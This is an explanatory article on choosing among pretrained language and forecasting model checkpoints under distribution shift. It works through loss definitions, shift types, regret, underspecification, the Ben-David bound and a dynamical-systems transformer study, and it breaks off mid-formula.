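# Choosing pretrained sequence models under distribution shift, and why validation loss can mislead

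## The choice to be made and the terms it needs

Model selection is the step in which a developer chooses one of several trained models, the candidates, to put into use. Anyone who trains a language model or a forecasting model has to make this choice. Such a model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. One training run may leave twenty checkpoints. A search over settings, such as the size of each training step, may leave ten finished models, each with a different configuration.

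Most developers choose the model with the smallest held-out error, which is its prediction error on data set aside before training. This assumes that the data in use will resemble the training data, and often they do not. Many current models are pretrained, meaning that they learn once from a large, mixed collection of data. Users then apply them to their own data, either directly (zero-shot) or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data that differ from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD).

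Under distribution shift, the candidate with the smallest held-out error may not be the best one to use. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites some studies in which out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose almost linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and others in which the two had no correlation or a negative one. Anyone choosing a model has to tell these cases apart before putting it into use, and find another way to choose when held-out error is a poor guide.

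### How a sequence model predicts, and how to score it

A sequence model takes the beginning of a sequence and predicts what follows. For a language model the sequence is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score it, one looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. The average over a held-out text of $T$ tokens is the validation loss:

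$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model's loss would be 0 if it gave every correct token a probability of 1, and ln 4, about 1.39, if it gave every correct token a probability of 1/4. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$. In the second case it is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. On any one text, loss and perplexity rank the candidates in the same order.

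Text has so many plausible continuations that every model guesses wrong most of the time. Counting wrong guesses would be simpler, but the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) points out that error rates all close to one do little to separate good models from bad.

Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of language-model loss on 546 kinds of English text and code, recommends using one vocabulary for all models. When vocabularies differ, it uses bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. Checkpoints of a single run share a vocabulary, so the problem arises only when different models are compared.

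A forecasting model continues a series of numbers, such as hourly electricity demand. The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. It depends on the units of the series, so benchmarks usually rescale it. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) divides it by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. A score below 1 means the model was more accurate than the naive forecast.

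Many forecasters also express uncertainty by predicting quantiles, values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability $\tau$. Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, give the usual score for a forecast $\hat{y}$ and an outcome $y$, the quantile loss:

$$\rho_\tau(y,\hat{y}) = \tau\,\max(y-\hat{y},0) + (1-\tau)\,\max(\hat{y}-y,0)$$

Suppose the forecast for $\tau = 0.9$ is 100. An outcome of 110 gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while an outcome of 90 gives a loss of only 0.1 × 10 = 1. Because forecasting too low is penalized more, the average loss is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast one time in ten. At $\tau = 0.5$, the quantile loss is half the absolute error. A quantile forecaster's validation loss is the quantile loss averaged over all forecast steps and quantile levels. A few forecasters, including Chronos, sort values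 into bins and predict the next bin as a language model predicts the next token, so the first formula applies to them unchanged.

### Why held-out loss is the default

Validation loss is easy to compute. The target is the next token or value in the sequence, so nobody has to label the data, and one pass over the held-out set is enough.

Validation loss is also steadier than most task scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter language model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of training. The paper also scored benchmarks by the probability a model gives to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ranking 25 small models by exact answers matched the order of their larger counterparts for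 51% of pairs, which is about chance. When bits per byte was the score at both sizes, the figure was 90%. This is evidence that the likelihood score is less noisy, but it does not show that the model with the better likelihood solves more problems.

The main argument for held-out loss is statistical. If the held-out and deployment data come from the same source, the average held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the average deployment loss, and more data make it more precise. This is true only if the held-out data played no part in choosing the model. The lowest of twenty noisy losses tends to belong to a candidate that did well on that sample partly by chance, so it tends to understate that candidate's deployment loss. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) quantified this effect for a model that brightens dark photographs. Choosing among the checkpoints of one run using the test images, instead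 of separate validation images, raised the reported quality by 0.08 to 0.16 decibels on one benchmark, and by more on a second benchmark whose test targets were darker than its training targets. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate for the chosen model therefore needs another untouched set, even if the choice itself was sound.

### Three kinds of shift

The training data follow a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$, which can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sorts distribution shifts by which factor changes.

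In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Michel's example is a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used on social media comments. The comments are more informal, but translating them is much the same task. For forecasting, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists replacing or recalibrating a sensor, which changes the size of the readings but not the underlying process.

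In label shift, the outcome frequencies $p(y)$ change while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models to assign scientific papers to subject categories from their titles and abstracts. The mix of categories changed between 2000 and 2025, so a model trained on the early years has learned the wrong proportions for later ones. In forecasting, *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) treats price spikes as localized shifts that are hard to predict. If the price thresholds stay the same, a year with more spikes than the training years has different outcome frequencies.

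The third kind, concept shift, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Michel describes slurs that the groups they once targeted have reclaimed. The same sentence given to a toxicity filter may be an insult from one speaker and friendly talk from another. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares electricity demand in Boston on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, both weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two pronounced peaks on the 2019 date but was nearly flat on the 2020 date, under stay-at-home orders, with a small peak in the early evening. In California, day-ahead forecasts overshot by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020, even after a month of manual corrections. In Germany, the forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high.

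The kind of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. When Chen and colleagues added data on people's movements to the inputs, some of the changed relation between weather and demand became an ordinary change of inputs. The kinds are even harder to separate for a language model, because each token is first an outcome and then part of the next input. A move to a new type of text usually changes both the contexts and what tends to follow them. Holzinger and Colletti note that the kinds seldom occur alone.

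Much of the evidence therefore describes shift by domain, meaning a group of data with a common origin such as a hospital, a website or a customer. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, represents both the training and the deployment distribution as mixtures $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution in domain $d$ and $q_d$ is its share. Deployment data may come from domains that training lacked, such as unfamiliar code repositories, or from the same domains in new proportions, such as more online comments about a group that the training set rarely mentioned. For time series, *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between new periods and new users, and keeps a separate validation set for each.

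### A change of data and a change of task

Validation loss can also mislead because the developer may care about something other than loss. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the loss used for training, the criterion used to pick the checkpoint and the metric the developer ultimately cares about, such as accuracy. These can disagree even without shift, when all the data come from one source.

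Some studies change only the data. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) computes perplexity on 11 outside collections, from Wikipedia articles to European Court of Human Rights cases, using the same procedure as for the training distribution. Magnusson and colleagues warn that gaps in perplexity between collections can come from how each collection was processed rather than from what a model knows about the subject. They found a model with a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it.

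Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, measured both changes in one experiment, using models that learn from molecules written as strings of characters. Over 17 checkpoints of a run, the loss kept falling both on held-out pretraining data and on the molecules of the later tasks, so the change of data did no damage by that measure. But when the researchers froze the model and trained a linear predictor on top of it to estimate chemical properties, lower pretraining loss went with worse predictions in 26 of 36 tasks. A developer in that position would have to score the model on the task itself to find the problem, because the usual loss would keep improving even on deployment molecules.

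### Selection rules, regret and rank agreement

A selection rule is a fixed procedure that takes the available measurements and returns one candidate. "Keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss" is a selection rule, and so is "keep the last checkpoint".

Regret is the price of following the rule. Let $M(\theta_k)$ be the deployment performance of candidate $k$, with higher values better, and let $\hat{k}$ be the candidate the rule picks:

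$$\text{regret} = \max_k M(\theta_k) - M(\theta_{\hat{k}})$$

If the best of twenty checkpoints reaches 80% accuracy in deployment and the chosen one reaches 78%, the regret is 2 percentage points. Apicella and colleagues divide this by the best score, which gives a relative gap of 2.5%. Regret measures how well the rule selects, not how good the model is, so picking the best of ten poor candidates gives zero regret. Published regret figures tend to be too high because researchers identify the "best" candidate from the same noisy test scores they use to calculate regret, and luck inflates its score.

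Rank agreement is the degree to which two measures put the candidates in the same order. Its simplest measure is the share of candidate pairs that both measures order the same way. *DataDecide* (2025), which used small language models to predict which training data would suit a larger one, calls this share decision accuracy. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for a complete reversal. Kendall's tau rescales this share, $a$, to run from −1 to 1, and equals $2a - 1$ when there are no ties. Spearman's rank correlation, which Sagawa and Kojima use, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

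Poor rank agreement does not always mean a large loss of performance. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the configuration with the best validation score was not the best on at least one outside test set, but the searches did not establish a measurable loss of performance from choosing that way. The loss was clearer in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which tested training methods meant to help models cope with new domains. In one setting, a network trained with these methods scored 1.03 percentage points below ordinary training when checkpoints were chosen on source-domain validation data, but 2.80 points above it with the best target-domain checkpoints from the same runs. Selection on source-domain data had missed better checkpoints. For a single decision, regret is the number that matters, but rank agreement uses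 every candidate and so gives a better idea of whether a measure will work on the next set.

### Four levels of knowledge about deployment

The rules a developer can use to choose a model depend on what is known about the deployment data. Here, data is "labelled" if the correct outcome is known. In plain text prediction the text itself contains the label, and in forecasting the outcome becomes known later, but for tasks such as translation or diagnosis someone has to supply the label.

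1. The developer has labelled examples from deployment and can score every candidate on them directly. The difficulty is usually that there are few. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* deals with the question of which examples are worth labelling.

2. The developer has no labels from deployment but has labelled data from several other domains. Leaving a whole domain out of training and validating on it imitates the move to a new one. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) contrasts this with validation on fresh examples from the training domains, which involves no such move.

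3. The developer has deployment inputs without outcomes, such as users' questions without correct answers. Methods in *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for models that stand in for physical simulations, use such inputs to estimate how much more common each input is in deployment than in training, and weight the validation errors accordingly. The calculation is valid only if $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, and inputs alone cannot confirm that.

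4. The developer knows nothing about the deployment data and must choose from the training distribution alone. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tunes every method this way, on the ground that a practitioner must do so before deployment.

Tests of zero-shot forecasting are at the fourth level by definition. Oreshkin and colleagues, for example, do all model selection on splits of the source data and use the target series only for the final evaluation. A company that adopts a pretrained forecaster often has more information, because it usually has some history of its own series. The most recent part of that history can serve as labelled examples, as long as the future resembles it.

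## Why the model with the lowest loss can do worse after a shift

### Common inputs count for most

Validation loss is an average over examples, so each kind of input counts in proportion to its share of the training data. If those shares change in deployment, a different model may have the lowest average loss, even if every model performs the same as before on each kind of input.

Suppose the inputs fall into two groups. Group 1 makes up 95% of the training data but only 40% of the deployment data. Group 2 makes up the other 5% of the training data and 60% of the deployment data.

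| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on group 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Loss on group 2 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| Validation loss (95% and 5%) | 1.10 | 1.125 |
| Deployment loss (40% and 60%) | 2.20 | 1.40 |

Model A's validation loss is 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 1.10, which is lower than B's loss of 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 1.60 = 1.125. In deployment, however, A's loss is 0.80 higher than B's. A much smaller shift would also reverse the order. B's loss is 0.10 higher than A's on group 1 and 1.40 lower on group 2, so the models have equal loss when group 2's share $q$ satisfies $0.10(1-q) = 1.40q$, which gives $q = 1/15$, or about 6.7%. An increase in group 2's share from 5% to 7% is therefore enough to make B the better model.

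A developer who knows each group's share of the deployment data can use those shares to recompute the average loss. One who has only unlabelled deployment inputs can try to estimate suitable weights from them. Without either, a developer can still compare the models' losses in each group to see whether the choice depends on the mix. If one model has the lower loss in every group, it also has the lower average loss whatever the shares are.

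Real inputs seldom fall into two tidy groups. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place test questions on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. A benchmark has one mix of difficulties, $\nu$, and the intended use has another, $\mu$. Let $D_\nu$ and $D_\mu$ be the difference between two models' average scores under each mix. The paper proves that

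$$|D_\nu - D_\mu| \le L\,W_1(\nu,\mu)$$

Here $L$ is the most that the gap between the models can change per unit of difficulty. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. If $L$ is 0.5 and $W_1$ is 0.1, the gap can change by at most 0.05, so a model that leads by 0.06 on the benchmark would still lead, but one that leads by 0.03 might not. When Sun and colleagues compared 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulties, 10 were at a distance of 0.10 or more. An even spread is only a neutral reference, so this shows that benchmarks are lopsided, not that their rankings are wrong for any particular use.

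Kinds of input that never appear in the validation data don't affect the validation loss. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, then in the worst case no amount of retesting on the existing questions will reveal the improvement.

### Lower loss with fewer right answers

Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer got more probability than the others, while log loss depends on how much it got. A model can therefore lower its loss by becoming more confident in answers it already had right, even as it gets more of the harder examples wrong.

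The table shows the probabilities that two models give to the correct answer on five questions with two options each. A model answers correctly when that probability is above 0.5.

| Question | Model C | Loss of C | Model D | Loss of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Easy 2 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Easy 3 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Hard 1 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 0.799 |
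| Hard 2 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 0.799 |
| Average loss | | 0.453 | | 0.350 |
| Right answers | 5 of 5 | | 3 of 5 | |

Model D has the lower loss but gets two fewer questions right, even without a shift. If there are more hard questions in deployment, D's accuracy falls further behind.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out how accuracy and confidence trade off in a simplified case. Their imaginary classifier chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, $1-\gamma$. If it is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its average log loss is

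$$L = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.592. A model with a confidence of 0.7 needs an accuracy of only about 72% to match that, so a less accurate model can have the lower loss. At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of about 87%, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. A model that is right 85% of the time at that confidence has a loss of 0.70, which is higher than the 80% model's.

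Overconfidence matters more after a shift because the model makes more mistakes, often with the same confidence. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these longer strings had one of the highest losses on them and was also among the most confident.

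In that experiment, even the loss on the deployment data would have been a poor guide. But the experiment used a single artificial task, chosen because transformers are known to struggle with longer strings. It shows that the reversal can happen in a trained network, but not how often it does.

Averaging over a long output can also hide a mistake. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 at one position, that adds 4.6 to the total loss, but only 0.0046 to the average over 1,000 tokens. On a task where one wrong digit ruins the answer, a model that fails can therefore have almost the same average loss as one that succeeds. Veličković and colleagues prove a version of this for copying strings of bits. If a transformer of a common design correctly and confidently copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string, then once the stretch is long enough, there is another string, different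 by one bit, that the model copies wrongly with nearly the same average loss. They saw the same pattern, with some noise, in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google.

### Many models fit the training data equally well

In the two-group example, the developer could have seen that A was risky by looking closely at group 2. Sometimes, though, no part of the validation data distinguishes a good candidate from a bad one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model the developer gets then depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, which the software uses to generate the initial weights and the order of the examples.

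One of the paper's examples is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, the disease spreads at a rate $\beta$ and each person stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so we can estimate only that difference from early data. Growth of about 10% a day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$. At the peak, about 6% of the population is infected under the first pair and about 30% under the second. Holding out some of the early days for validation wouldn't help us choose between them, because both versions predict those days equally well.

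In the best-known case in language, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on a dataset called MNLI. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

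The researchers then tested all the runs on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. This works often enough on MNLI, but it fails when the words change roles, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Every run scored at least 93% on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs where it gives the wrong answer, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that only swap subject and object, where guessing would give 50%.

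*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up research on the same 100 models. The runs that did fairly well on the difficult pairs and the runs that failed lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training had produced two kinds of solution that performed similarly on MNLI.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with a larger BERT of 340 million parameters. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Validation accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The pretraining seed also made a difference. Validation accuracy was a better predictor of accuracy on MNLI pairs with added spelling errors, where the rank correlation was about 0.4, perhaps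 because handling typos is closer to the original task than resisting a shortcut.

These results come from older models that are tiny by current standards, so we can't use them to estimate how large the spread would be today. They also compare accuracies, so the runs' validation losses may have differed more than their scores. The related evidence for current language models comes from models that had equal pretraining loss but different results on later tasks.

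A weak correlation among such similar runs may partly reflect noise in the validation scores. If the candidates hardly differ on the training distribution, their validation ranking is mostly luck and won't predict their ranking after a shift. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this noise by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset of paraphrases. Error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model, but the researchers estimated that only 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs. The HANS results are also harder to attribute to a noisy test, because accuracy on the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails had a standard deviation of 12 points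 across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs.

Underspecification also affects models that read sequences of measurements. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 hospital patients. On ordinary test data, the networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well they flag true cases. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Scores fell and spread further apart, because some networks had relied more than others on when and how doctors order tests. These ordering patterns differ between hospitals, so a network that relies on them may do badly at a new one.

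In all these cases validation does not distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. It can also rank the bad one higher. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have had a worse validation score. But the model is meant to be used before a doctor has judged a spot suspicious, when the marks would be missing. More validation data from the same source would only have made choosing the wrong model more certain.

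### Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence

Log loss on new data has two parts. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the possible outcomes in some context and $q$ the model's probabilities. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the outcome is uncertain. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities. It is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. For a sequence, both parts are averages over the contexts that occur in the data.

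Suppose demand for electricity rises in 50% of hours in the training data but only 30% in deployment. One model always assigns a rise a probability of 0.55, and another always assigns it 0.40.

| | Training distribution | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a rise | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Entropy | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Loss of the 0.55 model | 0.698 | 0.738 |
| Its divergence | 0.005 | 0.127 |
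| Loss of the 0.40 model | 0.714 | 0.632 |
| Its divergence | 0.020 | 0.022 |

The 0.55 model is closer to the training distribution, and the 0.40 model is closer to the deployment distribution. Entropy is the same for all candidates on the same data, so the difference between their validation losses equals the difference between their divergences from the training distribution. The developer needs a model with a small divergence from the deployment distribution, and a low validation loss doesn't ensure that.

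The example also shows why a rise or fall in loss after a shift is not a reliable way to judge a model. The 0.40 model's loss falls from 0.714 to 0.632 because the deployment data are easier to predict, even though its probabilities have become slightly less accurate. A rise in loss may likewise come from noisier data that no candidate could predict better.

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, used this split to predict how badly forecasters would do on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers to forecast one physical system each and tested them on a different one. To estimate the divergence, they fitted a simple model of which values tend to follow which for each system, then compared the two models. Over 500 pairs of systems, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the transformer's loss on the new system.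 The estimate is useful for judging how risky it is to use a model on a new system, but it can't help to choose between checkpoints, because it uses only the two systems' data and so is the same for every checkpoint.

### What the Ben-David bound limits

A well-known theorem puts a ceiling on the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that give yes-or-no answers and count the share of wrong ones. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the deployment distribution the target, $T$. For every classifier $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers under consideration,

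$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the classifier's error rate in deployment, which the developer doesn't know.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on the training distribution, which held-out data estimate.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)$ measures how different the two sets of inputs look to classifiers of this class. Take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. The term is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Estimating it takes inputs from both distributions but no labels, and the full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.
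- $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. It is large when the right answers have changed so much that no one classifier suits both distributions.

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most $d/2$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error plus $d/2$ plus $\lambda$, which is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on the two distributions.

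Similar inputs do not guarantee a small bound. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that $\lambda$ may be large even when the divergence between the inputs is zero, and that estimating $\lambda$ usually requires some labelled target data. A developer with only unlabelled deployment inputs can therefore measure the divergence but has to assume a value for $\lambda$.

The bound also does little to help with choosing a model. Both $d$ and $\lambda$ depend on the class and the two distributions, not on the candidate, so they add the same amount to every candidate's bound. The candidate with the lowest bound is therefore the one with the lowest validation error, and it need not have the lowest deployment error.

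Ben-David and colleagues also prove the limit in the other direction, so source error and target error differ by at most $r = \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$. Suppose one candidate has a source error of 10%, another has 12%, and $r$ is 8 percentage points. The first candidate's target error may then be anywhere from 2% to 18% and the second's from 4% to 20%, so either could be better on the target. The theorem guarantees that the candidate with the lower source error also has the lower target error only if their source errors differ by more than $2r$, or $d + 2\lambda$. That is 16 points here, and candidates in a real search are rarely that far apart.

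The bound may guarantee nothing for large neural networks. If the class is flexible enough to tell source inputs from target inputs almost perfectly, $d$ approaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The formula also doesn't apply directly to log loss, because the proof needs a measure of disagreement that satisfies the triangle inequality. Ben-David and colleagues note that other losses give bounds of a different form.

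### When the order must stay the same

A has a lower loss than B when the difference on each example, B's loss minus A's, is positive on average. The order stays the same after a shift if this average is positive on both the training distribution and the deployment data.

If A has a lower expected loss than B in every context that can occur in deployment, it will stay ahead under any covariate shift, because such a shift changes the mix of contexts but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. With log loss, this guarantee requires $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so if A gives one next token more probability than B does, it must give some other token less. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ that makes the other token likely enough can then always favour B.

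The other guarantee requires a lead larger than the shift could remove. The limits from Sun and colleagues and from Ben-David and colleagues both give this kind of guarantee. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) combine a limit on the shift with a condition on the models. They ask why the accuracies of image classifiers on a new test set often lie close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the old one. Part of the answer is that better models mostly classify correctly the same images that weaker models do. Among 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the images that only the weaker model of a pair classified correctly made up less than 9% of all images, and less than 5% for most pairs.

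How much two models' mistakes overlap affects whether a shift can reverse their order. Mania and Sra construct three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% that make their mistakes independently. They then apply a shift no larger, by their measure, than the one between ImageNet and a later replica of it. The accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first two models change places. Their measure can also be used to calculate how large a lead must be to survive a shift. If the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is, a shift of that size can't reverse a lead of about 4 percentage points. If the weaker model is right on 5% of images where the stronger one is wrong, the lead must be about 9 points. Checkpoints from the end of one run usually differ by much less than that.

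Model rankings often stay much the same after a shift, even without such a guarantee. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that changing the scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks, changed models' scores but left their order roughly the same. The paper's explanation is that new scores rise with old ones, and individual models' deviations from this trend are too small to reverse the order of two models. One reason it suggests is that a better scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one.

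A relation between performance before and after a shift may hold for one shift and fail for another, so it has to be checked on the deployment data. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked models that classify images from swallowed capsule cameras, both on the dataset they were trained on and on two outside datasets. The two outside rankings agreed only weakly with each other. One model ranked eighth on the original dataset but second on one of the outside datasets, so a developer who had tested only the top few models from the original ranking on that outside dataset would have missed it.

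## Forecasting models on systems and periods they were not trained on

Researchers who generate time series from equations can control exactly how the test data differ from the training data. Bao and colleagues, whose divergence estimate appears in the previous section, did this with dynamical systems, which are sets of quantities, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, that change over time according to fixed equations. They trained a forecaster on one system and tracked its loss on both that system and a different one.

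### A transformer trained on one system and tested on another

The forecasting model received only one variable of its system. To turn this series into tokens, the researchers divided it by its mean absolute value and sorted the results into 100 bins of equal width. The model was a transformer, a network that predicts the next token by weighting the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It was very small, with two layers and one attention unit (a "head") in each, and could use up to 512 tokens of context. The researchers trained a new model for each of 100 pairs of systems, running 50,000 training steps and validating every 1,000.

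They followed three losses:

- The training loss, on the series the model was learning from, kept falling.
- The in-distribution loss, on a new trajectory of the same system from a different starting point, fell, rose and then fell again, ending up below its first minimum.
- The out-of-distribution loss, on a trajectory of the other system, also fell, rose and fell again, but earlier in training.

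This pattern, in which held-out loss falls, rises, and then falls again with further training, is called double descent. The textbook account includes only the first fall, while the model learns general patterns, and the rise, once it starts to memorize its training data.

Double descent makes "take the lowest validation loss" ambiguous. A developer who stops when the in-distribution loss starts to rise keeps a checkpoint near the first minimum, while one who trains to the end picks a much later checkpoint, because the second minimum is lower. Both ignore the out-of-distribution curve, which turns at different times. Bao and colleagues describe an early trade-off between the two kinds of performance, during which selecting on in-distribution loss gives a later checkpoint than selecting on the other system's loss. How much performance this would lose on the other system is unknown, because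 the curves are averages over 100 pairs and the paper doesn't test any selection rule or report regret.

Choosing the context length by validation loss would have led a developer to spend extra compute on a longer context that did little to improve forecasts of the other system. When the researchers retrained the model with longer contexts, the final in-distribution loss fell before levelling off, while the out-of-distribution loss levelled off early.

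### What the small transformer learns

The transformer could outperform simple baselines, such as always predicting the mean, when forecasting systems it had never trained on. Bao and colleagues explain this in two steps.

The model first uses past values to make up for variables missing from its input. For example, it takes two successive readings of a pendulum's angle to tell whether it is swinging left or right. Floris Takens proved that if the states a system settles into form a set of dimension $d$, then $2d+1$ successive values are enough to reconstruct the set's main geometric features. In tests on versions of the Lorenz-96 system with 3 to 25 variables, the number of past values that best described the transformer's predictions grew in proportion to the system's dimension, although each model had trained on a system with only three variables.

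The model then counts which states tend to follow which within its context, and forecasts from those frequencies. Together, these transition probabilities form the transfer operator. The researchers worked out the operator implied by the transformer's forecasts and compared it with one calculated from all the variables of the real system. The two agreed closely on the slowest patterns of change, which matter most for where the system spends its time.

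Counting also implies a particular rate of improvement. If $M$ states can follow the current one and the context contains $N$ examples of what came next, the expected divergence between the true and estimated probabilities is about

$$\frac{M-1}{2N}$$

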